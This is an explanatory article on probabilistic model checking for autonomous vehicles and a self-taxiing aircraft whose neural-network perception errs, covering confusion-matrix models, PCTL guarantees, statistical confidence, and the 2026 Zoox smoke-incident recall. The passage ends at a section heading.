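# Probabilistic safety verification of autonomous systems whose sensors can misperceive the world

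## Why does safety become a question of probability when sensors can be wrong?

Probabilistic safety verification is a family of mathematical methods for calculating, or at least bounding, the chance that a machine acting on imperfect sensor data will do something unsafe. Engineers model the machine and its surroundings, add the sensor errors, and work out the probability of a bad outcome, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or an aircraft rolling off a taxiway. Researchers apply these methods to self-driving cars, taxiing aircraft and small robots. Most of these machines interpret their sensor data with neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person.

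An incident on 20 June 2026 illustrates these errors. An unoccupied robotaxi belonging to Zoox, which Amazon owns, encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene nobody had cordoned off with cones. The robotaxi drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote Zoox employee then guided it backwards. This account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The report gives no location, but The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. Zoox identified no injuries and knew of no similar event, but it recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles and had an update running on them by 15 July.

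Zoox described the defect as software that in certain situations "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", and left the box for the cause empty.

### The closed loop

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) divides an autonomous vehicle into four parts. A sensor, such as a camera, produces an image. The perception component, usually a neural network, uses the image to estimate what the vehicle needs to know, such as its own position or the distance to the car in front. The controller uses that estimate to choose a command. The dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle, turn the command into motion. The camera then takes its next image from the vehicle's new position, and the cycle, called a closed loop, repeats. The survey's main example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The network estimates the aircraft's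 distance from the centre line, and the aircraft is safe as long as the true distance never exceeds a set limit.

The controller acts on the estimate alone, because it has no access to the true distance. A wrong estimate changes where the aircraft goes, and so changes the next image. That image may be harder or easier for the network to interpret, so an error can grow from one pass through the loop to the next, or it can disappear. If a network misses a parked car in one image but finds it in the next, a fraction of a second later, the error has probably done no harm.

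A network's accuracy on a set of photographs does not settle whether the vehicle is safe. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports an experiment that injected sixteen kinds of camera fault into Apollo, a driving system that combines cameras with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Only half of the faults caused many safety violations. Dust, mist, ice and a slightly displaced camera seldom did. The violations from the more harmful faults occurred when objects near the vehicle changed their motion, so safety depended on the traffic as well as the fault.

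### Three kinds of misperception

A misperception is any difference between the estimated and true state of the world that could change what the vehicle does. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception components, uses a broader definition that includes every mismatch, then sets aside the benign ones. For example, failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous if it is close but may not matter if it is far away. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) is more precise, treating an error as relevant to safety if and only if it changes the safety decision of the planning software. By this test, a false alarm in a neighbouring lane is not relevant to safety, but one in the vehicle's own lane may be, since braking hard unnecessarily has its own dangers.

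**Hardware failure** starts inside the sensor. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, catalogue such faults for cameras, lidar and radar. Camera pixels die and lenses crack. A lidar's laser loses power with age, which shortens the lidar's range. They list sensors that have drifted out of alignment and bugs in a sensor's built-in software separately, but both count as hardware failure here because the device no longer works as its maker intended.

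**Degraded conditions** interfere with what reaches a sensor without damaging the sensor itself. Low sun dazzles a camera, and fog scatters a lidar's laser pulses. Radar works well in fog, but highly reflective surroundings bounce its waves around and produce "ghost" objects that aren't there. These conditions come and go, and they can affect every camera on a vehicle at once.

**Wrong classification of a good reading** happens when the image is fine but the network misclassifies it. Possenti and colleagues don't cover these errors, because their catalogue ends where the sensor passes its data to the AI. Hu, in *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 paper from General Motors, gives two reasons why they occur. The training examples cover a finite range of situations, and a vehicle will eventually encounter one outside it. Even within that range,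 training reduces the average error across all the examples, and a low average can still include a few answers that are badly wrong.

Hu also simulated data that went missing, froze or arrived late, and found simple ways to catch each. An all-black image has no variation, a frozen image does not change from one frame to the next, and a slow program takes longer than usual. Misclassification has no such signature, so Hu had to compare the network's output with an outside reference, such as another sensor or a store of known objects, and that reference could also be wrong.

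The car industry has separate standards for different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any such malfunction, for instance because a vehicle cannot correctly perceive its surroundings. These include hazards caused by weather and by the shortcomings of AI. Another standard covers deliberate attacks.

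The Zoox incident is hard to classify. Smoke suggests degraded conditions, but the company described a software defect and fixed it in software. That account would be equally consistent with the cameras recording the smoke perfectly and the program not treating it as a reason to stop.

### Why nobody can prove that the car never collides

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry, and any single sensor reading may be wrong. The readings could then stay wrong until the car hits the lorry. A proof that the car never collides has to cover every sequence of events that the model allows, however unlikely, so only a car that stays parked can be proven never to collide. The collision remains possible even if a better camera cuts the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million, or if the car has a second sensor that can be wrong at the same time as the first.

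A system can still be proved safe if its sensor errors are limited. Mitra and colleagues list several closed loops that researchers have proved safe, but with simple sensor readings and no sensor noise. They also describe work on the taxiing aircraft in which the network could output anything, and an algorithm worked out which sequences of outputs would keep the aircraft on the taxiway. This proves that the aircraft is safe if the network produces one of those sequences. It is hard to show that a real network will do so, because networks can have billions of parameters, too many for existing proof methods, and nobody has a formal definition of a lane marking in terms of pixels to check a network against.

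The alternative is to leave the fatal sequence in the model and ask how likely it is. The difference between one in a hundred and one in a million then matters a great deal. The probability will be above zero, so somebody has to decide whether it is low enough.

### States, chains and choices

A model that can answer such a question begins with its states. A state is the set of facts about the vehicle and its surroundings that the model tracks, such as distance and speed. Facts the modeller leaves out do not affect the calculation.

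In a Markov chain, each state has fixed probabilities for the next state, regardless of earlier states. For example, it does not matter how the car came to be forty metres from the lorry. Real systems often violate this assumption, and the usual fix is to include the relevant history in the state, such as by recording the last estimate along with the distance.

A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, illustrate it with a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square, the robot can head east or southeast. If it heads east, it reaches the next square with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. The choice between east and southeast has no probability attached, and is called non-deterministic. A strategy is a rule that settles every such choice. Once the strategy is fixed,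 only chance remains, so the result can be analysed as a Markov chain.

The modeller can use a choice to represent either a decision by the controller or something unknown, such as what a pedestrian will do next. For a controller's decision, the engineer looks for the strategy that maximizes the probability of safety. For an unknown, the engineer finds the strategy that minimizes that probability and reports the minimum. The two calculations are nearly the same, but the minimum is a guarantee that holds for every possibility the modeller included.

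Model checking is the automatic comparison of a model with a precisely stated requirement, over everything that the model could do. The requirement is a formula in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens eventually, always or within a certain number of steps. Probabilistic model checking attaches probabilities. For the robot on its grid, one such requirement is

$$P_{\geq 0.8}\,[\,F^{\leq 10}\ goal\,]$$

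where $F$ stands for "at some point in the future". In words: whatever the strategy, the robot reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. For the taxiing aircraft, Mitra and colleagues write $P_{=?}[F(|cte| > d)]$, which asks for the probability that the aircraft's distance from the centre line, $cte$, ever exceeds the limit $d$.

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the technique to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to verify programs that make random choices. Engineers have since applied it to airbag designs and to the Bluetooth protocol, where the models had more than ten billion states. Tools such as PRISM and Storm do the computing. Researchers later modelled robots with unreliable sensors, and later still, systems that use neural networks for perception.

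### Chance and ignorance

Two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse when choosing the probabilities for such a model. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses a car to distinguish them. If the same force is applied to the car twice, it will not reach exactly the same speed, because of many small effects that nobody can determine exactly. This chance in the world is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, such as knowing only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. The mass is fixed, so a better scale would reduce the uncertainty.

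A detector's errors involve both chance and limited knowledge. Suppose a network misses some fraction of pedestrians at dusk. Whether it misses the next one is a matter of chance, but engineers can only estimate the fraction from the dusk images they have. If they put the estimate into a Markov chain as though it were the true rate, the model checker will return an answer to many decimal places that is no better than the estimate. Badings and colleagues add that the best strategy for a model is often highly sensitive to small changes in its probabilities, so a modest error in the rate can lead to a poor strategy.

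They do accept that a model can represent ignorance as probability when there are grounds for saying how likely each value is. Without such grounds, the cautious approach is to state a range of values and assume the worst case within it.

### Checking a model and driving on roads

Model checking can fail because the model is wrong. Road testing avoids this problem by using the real vehicle, with its real network, in real weather, but it covers only what happened during the test. Mitra and colleagues make the same point about simulation, which can handle full-scale systems but gives no guarantee about runs that nobody simulated. This is a serious limitation for rare events, because a car that is slightly too dangerous will usually get through a test without incident, just as a safe car would.

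A model checker accounts for every run of the model, including the rare ones, and weights each by its probability. It cannot account for conditions the model leaves out. Mitra and colleagues warn that researchers often build the description of perception from a fixed set of images, so the resulting assurance holds only while the vehicle stays within a narrow range of conditions. If someone had verified the Zoox robotaxi before June using a model without smoke, even a flawless verification would have had no bearing on the fire scene. Both methods are needed, because road data supply the error rates and the model is used to calculate what those rates imply over many turns of the loop.

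### A car, an obstacle and three chances to brake

The calculations in later sections use the following example. A car is moving towards a stationary obstacle in its lane. It has three chances to detect the obstacle, at long, medium and short range. If it detects the obstacle at any of these ranges, it brakes and stops safely. If it misses all three times, it collides.

| State | If the car detects the obstacle | If it misses |
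|---|---|---|
| Far | Stopped | Middle |
| Middle | Stopped | Near |
| Near | Stopped | Collided |

The model has five states, and a car that has stopped or collided stays that way. With a probability of a miss at each of the three distances, the model is a Markov chain, and the goal is to find the probability that the car ever reaches the "collided" state. The horizon, the length of time that any guarantee covers, is three looks at one obstacle.

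The model leaves out false alarms, other traffic and wet roads that lengthen the braking distance. If there may be fog and nobody can give it a probability, the weather becomes a non-deterministic choice and the chain becomes a Markov decision process. The table also treats the chance of a miss at each distance as independent of earlier misses. A dead camera misses the obstacle at all three distances, and so may a network that was never trained on an obstacle of that shape, whereas a patch of mist might affect only the first reading. If an early miss makes a later one more likely, the states "middle" and "near" do not record enough about the past, and the modeller has to split them into more states.

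## What exactly does a probabilistic safety guarantee promise?

A guarantee might be that the car, starting 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second, has a probability of at least 0.99 of staying more than 5 metres from it until it stops, however the model's open choices are resolved. The engineers estimated the detector's error rates from test data, using a method that fails for at most 5% of the data sets they might have collected. The distances and speed come from an emergency-braking experiment in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The 0.99 and the 5% are invented for illustration.

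A safety guarantee covers only what the model defines as unsafe. In this experiment, a car that stops 4 metres short of the obstacle counts as a failure, even though it has touched nothing. Braking for a shadow and getting hit from behind doesn't count, because the model contains no traffic behind the car. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray) sets stricter rules. Its car must stop just before a stretch of pavement if a pedestrian is there, and stopping there for anything else, or stopping earlier, is a violation.

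The braking example has a limited horizon because the car always ends up stopped or collided after a limited number of steps, but a vehicle that keeps driving has no such end point. If it gets through each encounter safely with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it gets through a hundred of them with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, and this probability approaches zero as the number of encounters grows. A guarantee without a time limit therefore needs more than a high probability of safety in each encounter. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) obtains one by combining two results, that the system safely reaches a target set of states within a finite time and that it never leaves the set afterwards, as when a car safely stops for good.

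The guaranteed probability of success can depend heavily on where the system starts. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, simulated an agent that has to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, while a noisy sensor estimates where the waypoint is. They could guarantee success with probability 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from a quarter of that distance. Guarantees also differ in whether a bound covers one starting state or all of them together, and *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) proves both kinds. A bound of the first kind is correct with the stated confidence for a single chosen state, but if an engineer checks a thousand states this way, some of the bounds may well be wrong.

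The 0.99 is a lower bound for the worst case over the open choices, so the real car may do much better. In one of Peper and colleagues' tests, the guaranteed probability was 0.58, but the agent succeeded in every trial run.

### Writing the promise as a formula

One kind of temporal logic, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes a single run of the system. Besides $F$, its operators include $X$ (at the next step), $U$ (until) and $G$ (always, which some authors write as $\Box$). Cleaveland and colleagues express the absence of a collision as

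$$\Box\,(d > L)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $L$ is 5 metres. In words: at every step of the run, the car is more than 5 metres from the obstacle. A given run either satisfies this formula or violates it, and probability does not come into it.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds the probability by wrapping a statement about runs in the operator $P$. The table translates a few formulas of both kinds.

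| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| $G\,(pedestrian \Rightarrow F_{[0,5]}\ speed = 0)$ | Whenever there is a pedestrian, the car comes to a stop within 5 seconds. |
| $F\,G\ stopped$ | At some point the car stops, and from then on it stays stopped. |
| $P_{\geq 0.99}\,[\,G^{\leq 100}\,(d > 5)\,]$ | However the open choices turn out, the car keeps more than 5 metres away for 100 steps with probability at least 0.99. |
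| $P_{\max=?}\,[\,\neg hazard\ U\ goal\,]$ | What is the highest probability, over all strategies, of reaching the goal without entering the hazard first? |

The formula with the hazard comes from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, and the one with the pedestrian comes from Peper and colleagues. Peper and colleagues' plain-language version requires the car to stop whenever it *observes* a pedestrian, so a car that never detects anybody would satisfy it. Badithela and colleagues' rule is about what is actually on the pavement, so a missed pedestrian counts against the car.

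If the model gives error rates as ranges, the worst case is taken over the possible rates as well as the choices the model leaves open. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows how to check such models against every linear temporal logic (LTL) formula, including those with no time limit. The hard case is a range that starts at zero, because the worst case then also determines whether an event can happen at all.

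### Confidence in the data and safety in the model

Peper and colleagues keep three probabilities apart. They first collect runs of the system and turn the observed error rates into ranges, wide enough to contain the true rates with confidence $1-\alpha$. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of safety that those ranges allow, $1-\beta$. Together the two steps give a nested guarantee:

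$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \geq 1-\beta\Big] \geq 1-\alpha$$

The inner probability accounts for chance in the vehicle's next run, and the outer one accounts for chance in which data the engineers happened to collect.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 5%, $\beta$ is 1%, and a hundred teams each have their own vehicle and data. On average, at least 95 of the teams get ranges that contain the true error rates. If the model checker gives one of these teams a figure of 1%, its vehicle fails in at most 1% of runs. The other teams' ranges miss the true error rates. Their vehicles might fail in 3% of runs or in 30%, and the teams can't tell that their ranges are wrong.

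Somebody who wants a single number can count both kinds of bad luck. In the worst case, a vehicle with misleading data fails every time, so the overall chance of failure is at most

$$\alpha \times 1 + (1-\alpha)\times\beta = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0595$$

which is just under 6%, the sum of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Peper and colleagues' proof splits the cases in the same way and gives no credit at all for runs with misleading data.

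Adding $\alpha$, the chance that the data were misleading, to $\beta$, the bound on the chance of failure per run, hides how the risk is split. The total is 6% whether $\alpha$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 1% or the reverse, but the difference matters to an operator planning a thousand runs. With $\beta$ at 1%, the operator should expect at most 10 failures unless the data were misleading, whereas with $\beta$ at 5% the expected number could be 50 even if the data were fine. More driving doesn't average out the risk of misleading data, because a team that was misled runs the higher risk of failure on every trip.

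The 5% is the maximum chance that an unsafe vehicle gets a passing result. The chance that a vehicle with a passing result is unsafe can be much higher. If all hundred teams had built unsafe vehicles, up to five on average could still pass, and every one of those results would be wrong.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) draws a related distinction for conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound a new one. The usual conformal guarantee is an average over all the data sets the engineers might have drawn. With 99 past errors and a target of 90%, the bound covers 90% of new errors on average, but by the paper's formula the coverage varies between data sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The nested guarantee is stronger because it holds for most individual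 data sets.

Some researchers want to eliminate the inner probability. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes it as undesirable in certain safety-critical uses because it permits violations in a small share of cases. The survey describes an alternative that assumes a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between neighbouring states.

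The third probability matters when the vehicle moves somewhere new, such as a city with different weather. Peper and colleagues collect fresh data there and calculate a probability $1-\gamma$ that the new environment's error rates fall inside the ranges already in the model. This is a posterior probability, a degree of belief based on a starting assumption and the new data, whereas $1-\alpha$ is the success rate of a procedure. In the new environment, $\gamma$ replaces $\alpha$, so with probability $1-\gamma$ the vehicle is safe in at least a share $1-\beta$ of its runs.

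Wider ranges make it more likely that a new environment fits the model, but they also require the model checker to account for worse cases, which lowers the guaranteed safety. In the waypoint simulations, $1-\gamma$ was between 0.65 and 0.78 even when the environment had not changed at all. Doubt on that scale would far exceed a $\beta$ of 1%.

### From one encounter to a whole fleet

A model checker typically returns a probability per run, such as one approach to one obstacle. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets its limits per unit of time in use, with a separate limit for each level of severity. The link between the two is exposure, meaning how often the vehicle meets each kind of scenario. If a car fails in one encounter in a million and has ten encounters an hour, then

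$$10^{-6}\ \text{per encounter} \times 10\ \text{encounters per hour} = 10^{-5}\ \text{per hour}$$

or one failure per 100,000 hours on average. For several kinds of encounter, the hourly rates add up. The sum is the expected number of failures, and it stays correct even if failures come in clusters.

Results that look good per run can look worse after this conversion. Peper and colleagues verified that a simulated toy car climbs a hill with probability at least 0.9991 from favourable starting points. A road car with the same bound for each encounter could fail once every 111 hours.

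Exposure can also change with the vehicle's own decisions. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) warns that this dependence can be strong in its examination of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. A car that keeps to motorways meets few pedestrians, so a figure of ten encounters an hour may no longer hold after a change of route or a software update. The paper also points out that a worked example in the standard needs a sum over hazardous behaviours or scenarios. Otherwise, each hazard could pass individually while the total is too high.

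A perception error rate must also be converted into a vehicle failure rate, because the traffic or another component can keep an error from causing a failure. Using data from German motorways, *MTBF Model for AVs* calculated that the perception error rate had to be below $10^{-5}$ for a vehicle to average a million hours between failures.

One failure per million trips probably sounds fine to a passenger. If each vehicle makes 20 trips a day, a fleet of 105, the number Zoox recalled, would have about 0.8 failures a year. A fleet of 10,000 with the same guarantee per trip would have 73, more than one a week. If all 10,000 run the same software, misleading data would cause the guarantee to understate the risk for all of them at once.

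### What an average can hide

Suppose 1% of trips are in fog, and the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000 on a foggy trip and 1 in a million on a clear one. The average over all trips is about 2 in a million. A guarantee about that average would be true even though the risk on a foggy trip is fifty times the average.

Badithela and colleagues avoid this by defining the probability of safety for one starting state and one true state of the surroundings, so the case with a pedestrian has its own figure. To get an overall average, an engineer would also need to know how often each case occurs. If the model treats the weather as an open choice, the bound also holds in fog, but the engineer has to report the fog figure, 1 in 10,000.

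An overall miss rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group of people. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li et al., 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that they missed 23.8% of adults and 43.9% of children on average. Because the images contained 19,524 labelled adults and only 591 children, the combined miss rate is about 24%, barely above the rate for adults. It would be only 26% if the detectors had missed every child. At night they missed 37.7% of adults and 63.2% of children.

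Those detectors are now old, and the best of them did far better overall, but better detectors do not necessarily close the gap. One that missed only 5.2% of adults still missed 26.1% of children. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested some newer detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians and found a bias against people seen from the side, who are typically the ones crossing the road. At one setting, the detector with the lowest overall miss rate missed 5.6% of pedestrians, and its miss rate was 6.4 percentage points higher when a person's left ankle was hidden than when it was visible.

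All of these are miss rates for single images, and they don't give the chance of a collision because a car gets many images of the same person. But a model that uses the overall miss rate will give the same collision probability for a child as for an adult, and will underestimate it for the child.

### A guarantee about a model and a guarantee about a car

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, use the term abstract guarantee for a property of a model $m$ and the material that engineers used to build it, $x$, such as a set of test images. An operational guarantee concerns a real system $w$ in a real environment $e$, and observation could prove it false. Assumptions join the two:

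$$(m,x \models \hat{G}) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w,e \models G)$$

If the model has the abstract property $\hat{G}$, and the assumptions $A$ hold for the whole combination $u$ of system, environment, model and data, then the real system has the operational property $G$. One common assumption is that the images the car captures on the road follow the same distribution as the images in the data set. Smoke on the road would violate this assumption if the data set contained no images of smoke.

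Cleaveland and colleagues call a model conservative if its worst-case probability of safety is no higher than the real system's, so a bound proved for the model also holds for the system. They prove that their method produces conservative models with high probability. The proof assumes, among other things, that they have not underestimated how much the detection rate varies within each band of distance. Nobody knows the true variation for a real neural network, and they leave the theoretical study of that assumption to future work.

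Many authors are less explicit. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin surveyed 104 papers on the control and verification of machines run by software, and collected 423 assumptions from them. Over half of the labels they attached to these assumptions concern the mathematical model, and only 8.5% concern sensing or perception. They acknowledge that some papers may include their perception assumptions in a larger model. Many of the safety claims also hold only from particular starting states, and a reader who misses that restriction could think they apply from any starting state.

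## How is a misperceiving sensor put into a model and checked?

A colour image of only 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 numbers, so no model checker can check every image that a camera might produce. Engineers can leave images out of the model by replacing the camera and the neural network with a table that gives the probability of each possible estimate for each true state of the world.

Roboticists were already analysing Markov chains with sensor errors by 2012, but their analyses needed the error probabilities as an input. In 2021, Badithela and colleagues showed how to get these probabilities from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a network perceived each true state as each possible state. Developers routinely make these tables to see how well a network performs.

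### From test images to a Markov chain

Suppose engineers have 1,000 test images of an obstacle at long range, and the network detects the obstacle in 600 of them. The row of the confusion matrix for this true state contains 600 under "obstacle" and 400 under "clear road". Dividing by the total for the row gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In general, if $C[s,\hat{s}]$ is the number of images with true state $s$ and estimate $\hat{s}$, then the probability of that estimate is

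$$\alpha(s,\hat{s}) = \frac{C[s,\hat{s}]}{\sum_{u} C[s,u]}$$

The map $\alpha$ covers everything between the world and the estimate, including the light, the weather, the lens and the network. The engineers need the true state for every test image, but don't need to look inside the network. The size of the table depends on the number of states, so a network with a billion parameters is no harder to handle than one with a thousand.

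The next step is to add the controller and the dynamics. The controller $K$ turns an estimate into a command, and the dynamics $f$ turn the true state and the command into a new true state. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the total probability of all the estimates that lead there:

$$P(s,s') = \sum_{\hat{s}\,:\,f(s,K(\hat{s}))=s'} \alpha(s,\hat{s})$$

If two estimates produce the same command, this sum adds them together, so confusing one with the other makes no difference to the chain.

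The model checker then calculates $x_s$, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $s$. These probabilities satisfy the reachability equations:

$$x_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \\ 0 & \text{if no unsafe state is reachable from } s \\ \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the last line, the risk in a state is the average of the risks in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The middle line is needed for states like "stopped". A stopped car stays stopped, so the last line would give $x = x$, which is true of any number. There is one linear equation per state, and a computer can solve them together even for very large models. For a horizon of $n$ steps, the tool sets $x^{(0)}_s$ to 1 for unsafe states and 0 for the rest, then applies the weighted average $n$ times, keeping the unsafe states at 1.

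Consider the car that has three chances to detect a stationary obstacle. If it detects the obstacle with probability 0.6 at long range, 0.8 at medium range and 0.95 at short range, the equations can be solved backwards from the collision:

$$x_{near} = 0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$$
$$x_{middle} = 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$$
$$x_{far} = 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.004$$

The car hits one obstacle in 250. This probability is the product of the three miss rates, $0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.05$, so halving any one of them halves the risk. Raising the detection rate at short range from 0.95 to 0.975 therefore reduces the risk as much as raising it at long range from 0.6 to 0.8.

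### Steering an aircraft with a camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the self-steering taxiing aircraft, an experimental Boeing system. The system's 24-layer neural network, TaxiNet, uses a single image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. On 11,108 test images, its estimates were off by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees.

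To get a finite model, Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted these numbers into categories. There are five positions (on the centre line, two to its left and two to its right) and three headings (straight, left and right). The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 metres from the centre line, which puts it off the taxiway, or if it turns more than 35 degrees, because it would then be difficult to manoeuvre. This is the confusion matrix for the heading:

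| True heading | Perceived as straight | Perceived as left | Perceived as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The first row has 7,035 images, so the probabilities for an aircraft heading straight are $4748/7035 = 0.675$, $2139/7035 = 0.304$ and $148/7035 = 0.021$. The network therefore perceives an aircraft that is heading straight as heading left about 30% of the time. A second matrix does the same for position.

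The two safety questions, written in PCTL, are

$$P_{=?}[F(cte=-1)] \qquad P_{=?}[F(he=-1)]$$

Here $cte$ is the position, $he$ is the heading, and $-1$ marks a failure. The first formula is therefore about leaving the taxiway, and the second is about turning too far.

Păsăreanu and colleagues published the code of their model, so readers can follow the first few steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. According to the two matrices, the controller keeps it straight with probability 0.61, turns it left with probability 0.12 and right with probability 0.27. Most of the right turns happen because the network perceives a left heading and the controller corrects a deviation that isn't there. After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and heading right. If the network now perceives it as on the line and heading left, the controller turns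 it right again, and its heading exceeds 35 degrees. Almost 1% of runs end this way after two steering decisions.

After three decisions, the aircraft has turned too far in 1.7% of runs and left the taxiway in 0.9%. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to extend the calculation to longer horizons. A query covering 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. The system only steers the aircraft from one planned waypoint to the next, so a short horizon is enough.

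### Confidence intervals for the taxiing aircraft

All of these probabilities are estimated from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the chance of failure, at levels from 95% to 99%. FACT replaces each probability in the model with a symbol and derives a formula for the chance of failure. It then uses the counts in the confusion matrices to calculate the interval.

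FACT was much slower than PRISM. It could not get beyond four steps within two hours, and four steps allow only three steering decisions because the model's step counter starts at one. Even this required leaving out every error that never occurred in the images. In a three-step test, this shortcut cut the running time from 141 seconds to 6 and barely changed the range. However, a left-heading image could still be perceived as right-heading, even though none of the 2,101 left-heading images was. Interval models, which give each probability a range from the start, are another way to handle limited data.

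### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a check that rejects an image if the network is likely to be wrong about it. Using a separate set of 5,554 images, they looked for patterns of network activity that accompanied large errors. One pattern was a set of limits on the activity of seven artificial neurons. It occurred for 755 of the images, and the network was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees on every one.

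On the main set of images, 82.1% passed the guard. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops trying after ten failures in a row. The model treats the images as independent, so the chance of ten failures in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because low sun that spoils one image is likely to spoil the next.

PRISM found lower failure probabilities with the guard. Working through three steering decisions with the published code gives these figures:

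| Failure within three decisions | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turns more than 35 degrees | 1.71% | 0.76% |

The guard more than halves both risks, although it raises the network's accuracy only from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading.

### What the taxiing result assumes

The analysis assumes that the distribution of images never changes and that the test images are representative, independent samples from it. Even if these assumptions hold, the matrix averages over all the conditions in the images, so the error rate on wet evenings, for example, can be higher than the matrix shows.

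Păsăreanu and colleagues also treat errors in position and heading as independent, although glare could easily cause both at once. They point out that a single matrix for position and heading together would be more precise. It would have 225 cells (15 by 15), compared with 34 in the two separate matrices, so each cell would have far fewer images. The model also draws a new error at every step, independently of the last, even though consecutive images usually share the same light and weather.

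The model also simplifies the physics by leaving out the aircraft's speed and having each command move the aircraft from one category to another in a fixed way. The failure rates above are therefore useful for comparing versions of the system, but they are not predictions for a real aircraft.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to safety

Some perception errors add much more risk than others. The network perceived a right heading as left in 211 images. Correcting all of them would raise its heading accuracy from 70.0% to 71.9% and, according to the published model, reduce the chance of turning too far within three decisions from 1.71% to about 0.02%. Correcting 211 of the images in which it perceived a straight heading as left would raise accuracy by the same amount, but reduce the risk only to about 1.57%.

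Some errors lower the accuracy but do no harm. When an aircraft was on the far left of the taxiway, TaxiNet classified its position correctly only 25% of the time. In another 36% of cases it classified the aircraft as slightly left, and the controller issues the same commands for both categories. The dangerous errors were the 38% of cases in which it classified the aircraft as on the centre line.

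Badithela and colleagues found something similar with their simulated car, which must stop before the pavement only for a pedestrian. At each step, the network correctly perceives a pedestrian with probability 10/15, mistakes the pedestrian for some other object with probability 2/15, and perceives nothing with probability 3/15. The car slows down if the network perceives a pedestrian or an object, and speeds up if it perceives nothing.

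When the car starts at ten squares per step, it has to slow down at every step to stop in time. For the first nine steps, it makes no difference whether the network perceives a pedestrian or an object. Only at the last step must it perceive a pedestrian, since the car doesn't stop completely for an object. The probability of stopping correctly is

$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.089$$

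If every wrong label counted as a failure, the answer would be $(10/15)^{10}$, or about 0.017, which is five times too low.

Developers often tune a detector for high recall (the share of real pedestrians it detects), which usually lowers its precision (the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct). In the simulation, higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when nobody was there, which broke the other rule. The right balance depends on what the car must do, so it can't be determined from the detector's scores alone.

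*Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (2022) raises the related objection that standard scores ignore how road users move in response to one another. Missing a cyclist riding away matters less than missing one about to cross the car's path.

### Error tables that depend on distance

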